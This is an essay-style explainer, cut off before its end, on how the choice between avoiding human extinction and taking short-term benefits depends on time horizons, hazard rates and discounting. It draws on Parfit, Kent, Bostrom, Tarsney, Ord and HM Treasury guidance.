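# Avoiding ruin or taking near-term gains: how the choice changes over very long time horizons

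## What does it mean to weigh ruin against a near-term gain?

Some choices bring a benefit soon but carry a small chance of losing everything that would have come later. Philosophers, economists and risk analysts have asked how large the benefit must be, or how small the chance, before such a choice makes sense. For example, a government might consider a policy that would soon add as much wellbeing as everyone now alive gets, in total, from an ordinary year. The benefit would have no lasting effects, but the policy would raise the probability of human extinction by one in a million. Should the government adopt it?

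Ruin is an irrecoverable loss that takes all later value with it. For humanity, that means extinction or something just as final. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), defines an existential catastrophe the same way, as either extinction or an "equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". Wars, depressions and pandemics are not ruin if the survivors can rebuild, however many people they kill.

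The economist and politician Andrew Leigh distinguishes extinction from other catastrophes in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists commonly score a possible future by adding up the welfare of each moment in it. Leigh multiplies each moment's welfare by a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. An ordinary catastrophe lowers welfare for a time but leaves the survival term at 1. Extinction sets the term to 0 permanently, which eliminates the whole "continuation value", the value of everything that would otherwise have followed.

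The policy's benefit is a near-term gain, meaning it comes soon and does not last. Both the gain and the possible loss can be measured in years of present-day welfare. The gain counts as 1. Ten thousand further years with today's population and quality of life would count as 10,000, before any discounting. A later year could count for more than 1 if more people were alive or their lives were better.

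### The basic rule

The usual way to compare a sure benefit with an improbable loss is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Its expected value is 100 lives, so it beats saving one life for certain.

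Let *V* stand for the value of the future, meaning the expected sum of welfare still to come if humanity avoids ruin now, after any discounting. Let *b* stand for the gain and *p* for the added probability of ruin. If the government turns the policy down, the expected value is *V*. If it adopts the policy, the expected value is *b* + (1 − *p*)*V*. Adopting is better when

*b* > *p* × *V*,

that is, when the gain exceeds the added probability of ruin times the value of the future. Dividing both sides by *V* gives the break-even ruin risk, *b*/*V*, the added probability at which the expected loss exactly cancels the gain.

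In the example, *b* is 1 and *p* is one in a million, so the policy breaks even if the future is worth a million years of present-day welfare. If the future is worth 100,000 years, the expected loss is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, which is well below the one-year gain. If it is worth ten million years, the government would be giving up ten expected years to gain one. The result therefore depends heavily on the horizon, the length of future that the decision-maker counts. A government that counts only the next century would calculate an expected loss of just under an hour.

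*V* also depends on humanity's chance of reaching the later years, since extinction could come even if the government refuses the policy. The hazard rate is the probability of ruin per unit of time, given survival until then. The survival probability is the chance of having avoided ruin up to a given date. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the survival probability after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The expected sum weights each later year by the chance of reaching it.

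Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the hazard rate from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. The policy's one-in-a-million risk is slightly less than that ceiling for a single year. Human-made dangers may be far larger. Leigh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction over the coming century. If that risk were spread evenly, humanity would face a one-in-a-million chance of extinction roughly every five hours. Under the basic rule, the policy's risk still counts, however small it is by comparison. Background danger affects the calculation only by lowering *V*, and the extra risk threatens whatever *V* remains.

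The rule needs some care with *p*. In the example, the government incurs the risk once, by making the change, so it is a transition risk. A policy that left the world in a more dangerous condition would create a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. An extra risk of one in a million *per year*, kept up for a million years, would cut the chance of surviving that long to 37% of what it would have been. *p* is also the difference in risk between two courses of action, and neither has to be safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models in which standing still carries no danger. Where risky technologies already exist, they argue, further development can lower the total risk, and then there may be no trade-off.

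Some people reject expected value as the right standard for extinction. Coleman and colleagues mention one alternative, the lexical precautionary principle, which places avoiding catastrophe above ordinary benefits of any size, so no value of *b* could justify the risk.

### Thresholds that people have used

People have made decisions of this kind, mostly without stating a rule. Before the first atomic bomb tests, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) doubts that Compton's number came from a calculation. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the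 problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton made it up. Still, if the report is accurate, Compton thought that three in a million was about the highest risk the wartime effort could justify.

Kent's main case is a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York. Some critics feared it could create an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the probability of this over the collider's ten-year life was below two in a hundred million, and called the result safe. Kent multiplied the bound by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

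Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for the collider's benefits, because the people who would refuse to run it if it were certain to kill 120 people know what physicists could learn from it. Kent does accept part of the objection that he counts only the costs, when any risk worth taking must bring some benefit. He also stresses that the figure is an upper bound on the risk, and that the true risk may be zero.

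The count so far includes only people now alive. Kent then supposes that humanity keeps roughly its present numbers for the billion years that the Earth has left, which comes to about 10^17 lives of a hundred years each. The same bound then permits an expected loss of two billion lives. The probability is the same, but the answer has changed to a question Kent asks near the end of the paper, which is whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone.

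### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) posed a famous earlier form of this question in *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit thought most people would see a greater gap between peace and the war that kills 99% than between the two wars, but he believed the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

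Parfit considers the step from the smaller war to extinction worse than the step from peace to the smaller war, even though the latter kills ninety-nine times as many people. His reason is the future that extinction would rule out. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Extinction would end a history that may have hardly started, while the smaller war would only interrupt it if the remaining 1% can rebuild.

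Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree with his comparison. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to all the happiness that extinction prevents. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would say that the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries. The comparison therefore has some force even for readers who don't want to add up welfare.

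This argument has less force for anyone with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On that view, killing the last 1% is terrible for them, but the absence of their descendants does not make the outcome any worse. Also, the billion years is how long the planet will permit human life, whereas *V* is an expectation, and a high hazard rate could make it a small fraction of that figure.

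Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They gave British and American adults a version in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80%, and asked those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order which gap was greater. Only 23% of the British group and 19% of the American group sided with Parfit. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when the researchers added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, and to 77% and 67% when they described that future as very long and better than today in every way. More people also sided with Parfit when the version was about zebras (44% and 35%), which fits the researchers' explanation that people ordinarily focus mainly on the immediate suffering of fellow humans. Neglect of the long run explains only part of the response,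 since half of the British respondents who read the reminder still disagreed with Parfit.

Teaching people the basic rule does not seem to make them adopt it. Coleman and colleagues gave American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice problems, and told them to use it. Afterwards, the median participant said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 20% before preventing it became society's highest priority, compared with 22% in an untrained group. The training also did not change how participants ranked extinction against health care or education. The rule is therefore a standard for judging choices and a poor description of how most people make them, though none of this settles whether Parfit was right.

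### Three reasons for avoiding ruin

A person who turns down the policy in the example might have any of three reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

- The stakes are large: the future is worth so much that even a tiny chance of losing it outweighs the gain, and this holds for a single choice by someone with no dislike of gambling.
- The chooser is risk-averse: he or she prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome, and so might refuse even when the gain exceeds the expected loss.
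- The gamble will come round again: a chance that is negligible once becomes a near certainty over enough repetitions, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

Kent defends the expected toll of 120 deaths as a minimum, arguing that a risk-averse society should regard a two-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing six billion people as *at least* as bad as 120 certain deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) illustrates how much risk aversion can matter. In its model of an economy run by transformative AI, faster growth raises the extinction hazard, up to some limit. A planner whose risk-aversion parameter is above one tolerates very little of this hazard, however large the boost to growth. A planner at one or below tolerates much more, and the amount depends more strongly on the size of the boost. In standard models like this one, the same parameter also governs how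 quickly extra consumption stops adding to welfare, so the result doesn't reflect risk aversion alone.

A government that adopted a million policies like the one in the example, one after another, would have a 63% chance of causing extinction. The physicists who set the collider bound overlooked how risk accumulates when they wrote that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent points out that their bound is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth during such a run.

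### Why later welfare might count for less

The value of the future is a sum "after any discounting", and discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for appraising public projects, gives several separate reasons for discounting, with a number for each.

The standard discount rate for the first 30 years of a project is 3.5% a year, made up of three parts. Pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, accounts for 0.5%. An allowance for catastrophic risk adds 1%, since unforeseen disruptions may stop a promised benefit from arriving. The wealth effect adds 2%, because people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

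Only some of this applies to a choice about ruin. The wealth effect concerns money, so it isn't needed when benefits are already measured in years of welfare. Similarly, HM Treasury's guidance leaves the wealth effect out for health, which it discounts at 1.5%, because a year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise. The allowance for catastrophic risk resembles a hazard rate, but it covers events much milder than extinction. If the 1% allowance were humanity's annual risk of extinction, the species would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century.

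*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) distinguishes two dangers that give people a reason to want benefits early, their own death and human extinction. People who care about their children can partly make up for the first danger by having them, because the children can enjoy benefits that come after the parents die. Having children doesn't make up for extinction in this way, because no one would be left to enjoy the benefits.

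That leaves pure time preference, which discounts welfare itself and would apply even if survival were certain. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British government, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend keeping the rate at 0.5%. They acknowledge that some accounts of social welfare set it at zero, and that there is little good evidence of what the public prefers.

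## How does the weight on ruin grow as the horizon lengthens?

Under the basic rule, the break-even ruin risk is the gain divided by *V*, the value of the future. A longer horizon lowers that risk only to the extent that it raises *V*, and the extra years may add a lot to it or almost nothing. The simplest case is a steady future, in which each year of survival brings the same welfare, *v*.

A year that lies *t* years ahead can lose weight for two reasons. Humanity's chance of reaching it is *e*^(−*ht*), where *h* is the constant hazard rate. A decision-maker with a rate of pure time preference *δ* also multiplies its welfare by *e*^(−*δt*). Together the two factors come to *e*^(−*kt*), where *k* = *δ* + *h* is the combined rate. Impatience and danger are interchangeable here, since 0.1% a year of either has the same effect on *V*. Adding up *v* × *e*^(−*kt*) continuously from now until the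 horizon *T* gives

*V* = *v*(1 − *e*^(−*kT*))/*k*.

If *k* is zero, every year counts in full and *V* is simply *vT*.

While *T* is short compared with 1/*k*, discounting has little effect and *V* is close to *vT*. Doubling the horizon then roughly doubles the value of the future and halves the break-even risk. Once *T* is much longer than 1/*k*, the exponential term is close to zero and *V* levels off at *v*/*k*. The length 1/*k* is the effective horizon. A steady future that lasts that long has 63% of the value of an endless one, and a future three times as long has 95%.

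The table gives the break-even ruin risk for a gain worth one year of welfare.

| Horizon | *k* = 0 | *k* = one in a million a year | *k* = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 1% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion years | one in a billion | one in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion years | one in a trillion | one in a million | 0.1% |

The choice of *k* makes almost no difference to the weight on ruin over a century, but changes it by a factor of a million over a billion years. If *k* is 0.1%, the policy in the earlier example, with its one-in-a-million risk, is acceptable at every horizon. If *k* is zero, the government should refuse the policy if its horizon is longer than a million years. If *k* is one in a million a year, the policy's expected gains and losses almost exactly balance over any very long horizon.

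For a gain worth one year of welfare, the break-even risk stops falling at the combined rate for one year. If *k* consists entirely of hazard, a society with an endless steady future can accept about one extra year's worth of danger in return for one extra year's worth of welfare.

The rates people use or estimate in practice often imply short effective horizons. The British Treasury's 0.5% rate for pure time preference implies 200 years by itself. Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia in the coming century. If the risk stayed at that level forever, which is a large assumption, the horizon would be about 550 years. Natural hazards alone would give a horizon of 870,000 years at the upper limit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, one in 870,000 a year.

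All of these are far too short for the difference between billions and trillions of years to matter. Extending the horizon from a billion years to a trillion multiplies *V* by a thousand if *k* is zero, and by about ten if *k* is one in 10 billion a year. If *k* is one in a billion, the extension adds 58% to *V*, and if *k* is one in 100 million, it adds less than a hundredth of one percent. The longest horizons therefore matter only if *k* is below about one in a billion a year. At a hazard rate of one in a billion, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the next hundred million years.

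### How long the Earth and the stars will last

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* mentions two possible horizons. The first is the about 200,000 years humanity has left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. The second, which Parfit and Kent also used, is the billion years for which Earth stays habitable.

The Sun sets the second limit. As it burns hydrogen, its core becomes denser, fusion speeds up, and the Sun slowly brightens. According to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), the zone in which a planet can support life will move beyond the Earth's orbit in around a billion years. By that estimate, at least 82% of the Earth's natural habitable time has already passed.

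Plants might die out in two ways. In a warmer climate, rain wears down silicate rocks faster, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and could eventually starve plants of it. If this weathering responds only weakly to temperature, carbon dioxide stays up and the heat kills the plants instead. In 1982, Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that photosynthesis would last only another 100 million years. Caldeira and Kasting raised the figure to 900 million in 1992 by allowing for plants such as maize that can live on much less carbon dioxide.

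The latest estimates are longer still. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model, which predicts less warming as the Sun brightens than the simpler models used in most earlier work. They found that plants could last up to 1.84 billion years if the limit is carbon dioxide starvation and 1.87 billion if it is heat, by which time the Earth would be close to losing its oceans. The starvation figure assumes that some plants can survive on one part per million of carbon dioxide. With the conventional limit of ten parts per million, it drops to 1.35 billion. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tested whether weathering on the ocean floor and irregular volcanic activity might make life on land end much sooner, and concluded that complex life there will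 very likely last more than about a billion years.

The estimate has grown about eighteenfold in four decades. If *k* is zero, that cuts the break-even risk by the same factor. If *k* is one in a million, the increase makes no difference, because even the 1982 figure is a hundred times the effective horizon.

A civilization with enough engineering could outlast these dates. *Retaining Earth's Habitability* considers ways to keep the planet habitable even after the Sun becomes a red giant, which Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate will happen in about five billion years.

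A horizon of trillions of years depends on stars other than the Sun. Lighter stars last much longer. Adams and Laughlin (1997), in *A Dying Universe*, calculated that a star a tenth as heavy as the Sun burns for about 10 trillion years, compared with the Sun's 10 billion. New stars will also keep forming until the galaxies run out of gas. At its present rate of star formation, a typical disk galaxy would use up its gas in 5 to 15 billion years. But star formation slows as the gas thins, and dying stars return some gas, so Adams and Laughlin estimate that normal star formation will end between one trillion and 100 trillion years from now. The longest-lived stars will burn out on roughly the same timescale.

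### A future that grows as settlement spreads

Reaching those stars would make the future larger as well as longer, but it is uncertain whether anyone can do it. *Retaining Earth's Habitability* describes enormous technological, ecological and social obstacles to moving even a few people and a supporting biosphere between stars, and suggests that most of a future civilization may have to stay. If people can do it, though, yearly welfare will not remain at *v*. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and so does the number of stars they can use.

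Suppose the settlements produce *v*(*t*/*a*)^*n* of welfare a year, where *a* is the number of years until they first match the Earth and *n* is 3 for an expanding sphere. If *k* is zero, their total value up to the horizon is

*vT*^(*n*+1) / ((*n* + 1)*a*^*n*).

With *n* = 3, doubling the horizon multiplies this value by sixteen, but only doubles the value of a steady future. If the settlements match the Earth's annual welfare after 10,000 years, they are worth 250 billion years of present-day welfare over a million-year horizon. The break-even risk for a one-year gain is then about one in 250 billion, compared with one in a million for a steady future.

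With a positive *k* and an endless horizon, the settlements are worth *n*! × *v* / (*a*^*n* × *k*^(*n*+1)), where *n*! is 6 if *n* is 3. *V* still levels off, because exponential decline eventually outpaces any power of time, but its ceiling is now far more sensitive to *k*. If *n* is 3, cutting *k* to a tenth makes an expanding future ten thousand times as valuable, compared with ten times for a steady one. The next table adds the settlements to a steady Earth, again with *a* at 10,000 years and a gain worth one year.

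| Combined rate *k* | Break-even risk, Earth only | Break-even risk, Earth and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | one in 1,000 | one in 1,006 |
| 0.01% a year | one in 10,000 | one in 70,000 |
| 0.001% a year | one in 100,000 | one in 600 million |

If the weight on future value falls by 0.1% a year, settling the galaxy adds little to the total value, because the settlements become large only after their weight has almost gone. If it falls by 0.001% a year, the settlements account for nearly all of the total. Growth also means that more of the value comes later. If value stays constant each year, 99% of the total arrives within 4.6 effective horizons, where one effective horizon is 1 divided by the annual rate. If value grows with the cube of time, that takes about ten.

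The philosopher Christian Tarsney develops a more detailed version in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, comparing two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life in total. Work on extinction risk would, on a deliberately cautious guess, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. Tarsney asks how quickly later events would cancel that second benefit, either because humanity dies out after all or because another civilization would have taken its place. The rate of cancellation corresponds to *k*.

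If humanity stays on Earth, reducing extinction risk is the better use of the money only when the rate is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. The basic rule gives the same answer. Dividing 10,000 years of healthy life by the reduction in risk, two in 100 trillion, gives 5 × 10^17 years. Tarsney assumes that people on Earth live six billion such years annually, so the future would have to be worth 83 million years of steady welfare, which is the effective horizon at that rate. If people instead settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million inhabitants per star, the threshold is more than 10,000 times higher, at about 1.35 in 10,000 a year.

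Cubic growth also has a limit in Tarsney's model. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would reach the far edge of the Milky Way in about 1.3 million years, and stars beyond the galaxy are some 75,000 times sparser. Lowering the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 a year makes the reduction in extinction risk 10,000 times as valuable, as the formula predicts. Lowering it from one in a million to one in 10 million makes the reduction only about 30 times as valuable, because by then the settlers have filled the galaxy and have little left to settle.

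If yearly welfare instead grew exponentially, at a constant percentage above *k*, *V* would have no ceiling, and each extension of the horizon would add more than the one before. Economists often model consumption as growing this way, but Tarsney notes that they do not usually assume the same of total welfare, since each person benefits less and less from extra consumption. An expanding sphere also cannot supply exponentially growing resources.

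### How much is within reach

Over billions of years, the expansion of the universe also restricts settlement. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far anything leaving Earth now could ever get. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching ever faster, so even light leaving now can never reach galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. They are less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe.

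A civilization whose ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light can get only a tenth as far as light can, and so reaches a thousandth of the matter. But at any constant speed above about 2% of light's, settlers follow much the same timetable, reaching half of the galaxies they will ever reach within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. After around 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut our group of 55 galaxies off from all the others. Cubic growth therefore ends long before a trillion years have passed.

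These limits hold only if dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord says this is the most widely accepted model but is not settled. If dark energy grew denser, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, ending the future at a finite date. If the acceleration stopped, the number of reachable galaxies might be unlimited, though most of their matter might decay before anyone arrived.

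Ord also gives a reason the most valuable years might come very late. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. In about 500 billion years, the background radiation would be a trillionth as warm as it is now, so a given store of energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. If welfare came from digital minds, waiting might produce vastly more of it. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since hardware may never work at such temperatures. The value of waiting is also extremely sensitive to *k*. If *k* is one in a billion a year, welfare 500 billion years away has a weight of about 10^−217, and a trillionfold improvement is far too small to make up for that. If *k* is one in 100 billion a year, the weight is 0.7%, and the improvement is worth waiting for.

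Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates that the expected number of future lives is around 10^30, including digital minds. Kent calculated about 10^17 for an Earth that keeps its present population for a billion years. If each of Newberry's lives lasts a century, the future is worth roughly 10^22 years of present-day welfare, and a gain worth one year of that welfare would justify a risk of ruin of only one in 10^22.

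Newberry calls the estimate robust, and it falls only to about 10^28 under very pessimistic assumptions about how likely the most expansive futures are. But the estimate is an average over possible futures, and the largest ones account for most of it. In most of these, humanity spreads widely and lasts for millions or billions of years, so the estimate already assumes some chance that the hazard rate becomes extremely low.

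### Bostrom's argument about delay

If the reachable universe could hold so many lives, every year of delay in settling it might seem a terrible waste. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it has roughly 10^13 stars, each of which could power about 10^42 computer operations a second. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so the supercluster could run 10^38 simulated human lives at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 a second.

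Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulated brain would have a life worth counting. With 10 billion people around each star, the loss still exceeds 10^13 potential lives a second, which is more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth. Bostrom later looked beyond the supercluster to all the stars that humanity might reach, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia gives his estimates for these as about 10^35 biological people or 10^58 digital minds.

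On these figures, speeding up technology by one second would do more good than almost anything else a person could achieve. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone can realistically affect last for years or decades, so a delay loses far less of the future than an existential catastrophe, which removes all or most of it. (Bostrom's term is slightly broader than ruin because it includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, as well as extinction.) He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

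Simple arithmetic reproduces the figure. Suppose a settled universe would produce *w* of welfare a year for a billion years. One extra percentage point of probability of reaching that outcome is worth 1% of a billion years of *w*, or 10 million years of *w*. A delay of 10 million years would lose the same amount. If humanity would otherwise have only an even chance of success, the expected loss from a delay is halved, so the extra point is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

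The welfare per year, *w*, appears on both sides and cancels out, so only the length of the settled future affects the comparison. The result is the same whether each second of delay loses 10^29 lives, 10^13 or ten. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* similarly compares the losses as fractions of the attainable value. A decade's delay may lose about a billionth of it, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth.

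Bostrom's conclusion rests on several premises, some of which he states and some of which the arithmetic requires:

- Welfare adds up across people, and bringing a worthwhile life into existence counts as a gain. Someone with a person-affecting view would reject this.
- Welfare counts about as much in the distant future as it does now.
- If humanity escapes ruin in the near term, it will probably settle other stars, and the settlements will go on producing worthwhile lives for billions of years.
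- Delay postpones settlement without adding to the danger or shrinking the available resources by much.
- Expected value is the right standard, even for a small change in the chance of an enormous outcome.

Bostrom thinks people don't have to be strict utilitarians to agree. Those who value knowledge, character or beauty could reach the same conclusion if a significant part of what they value keeps adding up as there is more of it. He also says the argument still holds if the future is discounted to some extent.

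Safety automatically comes before speed only if *k* is small. With a constant *k*, the settled future has an effective horizon of 1/*k*, and when success is otherwise likely, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 1% of that horizon. That delay is 10 million years only if *k* is about one in a billion a year, the same rate at which the longest horizons begin to matter. At one in a million, it is 10,000 years, which is still far longer than any delay people are likely to cause. At 0.1% a year it is ten years, and at the Treasury's 0.5% it is two. Governments and companies could easily cause delays that long, so at these rates safety no longer automatically comes first.

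## Should welfare in the far future be discounted?

The British Treasury uses a pure time preference rate of 0.5% a year. Anyone who wants to give ruin much more weight than that rate allows needs a reason to set it at zero or very close to zero. Many philosophers think there is a good reason, but economists are divided.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually discount consumption, meaning goods and services measured in money. Their standard formula is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of saving in 1928, although he did not write it in this form:

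*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate on consumption, *δ* is pure time preference, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The curvature of utility, *η*, measures how quickly the welfare from extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If *η* is 1, an extra pound adds twice as much welfare for someone with half the income. If *η* is 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, it adds 2.4 times as much.

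The *Technical Annexes* to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* derive the formula from a simple model of welfare. An extra pound adds welfare in proportion to *c*^(−*η*), where *c* is what the recipient already consumes. If consumption grows at rate *g*, it is *e*^(*gt*) times as large after *t* years, and the extra pound adds only *e*^(−*ηgt*) times as much welfare. Pure time preference multiplies this by *e*^(−*δt*), so the weight on the pound falls at rate *δ* + *ηg*.

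With *δ* at 0.5%, *η* at 1.25 and growth at 1.5%, the formula gives a discount rate of about 2.4% a year. An extra pound in a century counts for about 9 pence today, but a given amount of welfare counts for 61% of what it would today. Most of the discount on the pound comes from growth, which gives no reason to care less about the recipient's welfare.

Economic growth may even be a reason to give ruin more weight. A richer person gains less from an extra pound, but extinction takes away the whole life, and a richer life is probably at least as good as a poorer one. The derivation of the consumption discount rate also assumes that a project changes total consumption only slightly, whereas extinction ends it. A government that mistakenly applied a 3% consumption rate to welfare would value an endless future of constant welfare at about 33 years of that welfare, and would accept a 3% risk of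 extinction for a gain worth one year of it.

The growth term also cannot last for billions of years. At 2% a year, consumption per person would grow by a factor of 10^23 in under 2,700 years. Ord's upper estimate for the number of stars within reach is also 10^23, so each person would be consuming as much as one person does today for every reachable star. People may come to value things that use little matter or energy, which could prolong growth, but a billion years at 2% would multiply consumption per person by a number with 8.6 million digits.

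When growth stops, *ηg* becomes zero and the discount rate on consumption falls to *δ*. Extra consumption still does less good because of past growth, but this reduction stops increasing. If consumption grew at 2% for 500 years and then levelled off, an extra pound would do about a 20,000th as much good as it does now (with *η* at 1), and that fraction would be the same a million years later. If people became poorer, *ηg* would turn negative and extra consumption would do more good.

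### The case against pure time preference

Pure time preference can go on compounding forever. The table shows how many future lives it takes to equal one life today.

| Pure time preference | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.5% a year | 1.6 | 148 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 1% a year | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10^43 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life now counts as much as eight billion lives about 2,280 years from now. A Roman in the third century BC who discounted at that rate would have thought one death in Rome at the time about as bad as the death of everyone alive today.

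Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had already argued that when people live cannot affect how much their happiness matters from an impartial point of view. Parfit compared time with space, where nobody thinks that a death matters less by some percentage for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it. Events further in the future are often harder to predict or control, but Parfit thought we should account for this directly, since predictability and control do not change by a fixed percentage each year.

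Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* suggests that Ramsey may not have been so firmly opposed to discounting future welfare. He elsewhere described his picture of the world as drawn in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time, and said that the eventual cooling of the world has almost no present value at compound discount.

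### The case for it

Few defenders of discounting claim that later welfare is worth less in itself. Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend discounting, call that idea absurd. They argue that people can still have reasons to be less concerned about later welfare, just as parents can put their own children first without thinking that other children matter less.

Some economists base the discount rate on people's actual preferences. Interest rates depend partly on how impatient savers are, and a government that ignores this may choose policies its citizens don't want. But people's impatience about their own spending is poor evidence of how they would weigh one generation's lives against another's, and later generations have no say. Even if everyone agreed on a rate, it could still be wrong. In its submission to Freeman and Groom's review, the research centre CETEx urged the Treasury to use a rate of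 zero, arguing that any higher rate favours the present generation in a way that is hard to justify morally.

A second argument appeals to special duties. Most people think they owe more to their family, friends and fellow citizens than to strangers, and such ties weaken over time. That might explain why I would favour my grandchildren over their grandchildren, but it gives me no reason to favour one stranger over another who will live later. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen answers that a government chooses on behalf of a whole generation. The next generation are collectively that generation's children, and later generations are more distantly related to it. Mogensen acknowledges that this argument supports discounting by distance in the family tree, which only roughly matches distance in time.

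Kinship could justify quite a high discount rate. If concern fell by a tenth with each 30-year generation, the rate would be about 0.35% a year, for an effective horizon of 285 years. But it seems odd for concern to keep falling towards zero. We owe something even to strangers, which is why Parfit thought that a discount based on special relations should level off. If concern for distant descendants never fell below 1% of our concern for people today, a billion steady years would still be worth at least 10 million undiscounted years. The policy with a one-in-a-million risk would then mean an expected loss of at least ten years, and the government should refuse it.

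Beard and Kaczmarek also appeal to fairness. Later generations will probably be richer, so it may be unfair to ask people now to make sacrifices for them. Parfit objected that some future people will be badly off, and that their contemporaries' wealth is no reason to discount their welfare. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries should be the ones to help, because it would be a smaller sacrifice for them.

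Economists usually include this concern for equality in *η*, which can have surprising consequences. When the climate economist William Nordhaus proposed a high value, Nicholas Stern and a colleague pointed out that a value of 3 would justify taking money from a rich person today to help someone with a fifth of the resources, even if more than 99% of the money were lost in the transfer. This is because each pound would do 125 times as much good for the poorer person. Beard and Kaczmarek would rather include the concern for equality in *δ*.

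I find the fairness argument much weaker for ruin than for saving. Fairness may be a reason not to make future people richer at our expense, but extinction would prevent them from existing, and their expected wealth is hardly a reason to allow that. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a preference for present welfare probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. But under the basic rule, any positive discount rate lowers *V*, so their conclusion needs other support, such as a duty of care or the interests of people already alive.

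### How much would full patience ask people to save?

The last argument for pure time preference is that, without it, morality would demand too much. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine someone who doesn't mind when they consume and whose investments always grow. That person would keep putting off consumption to invest more, and would live in poverty while becoming very rich.

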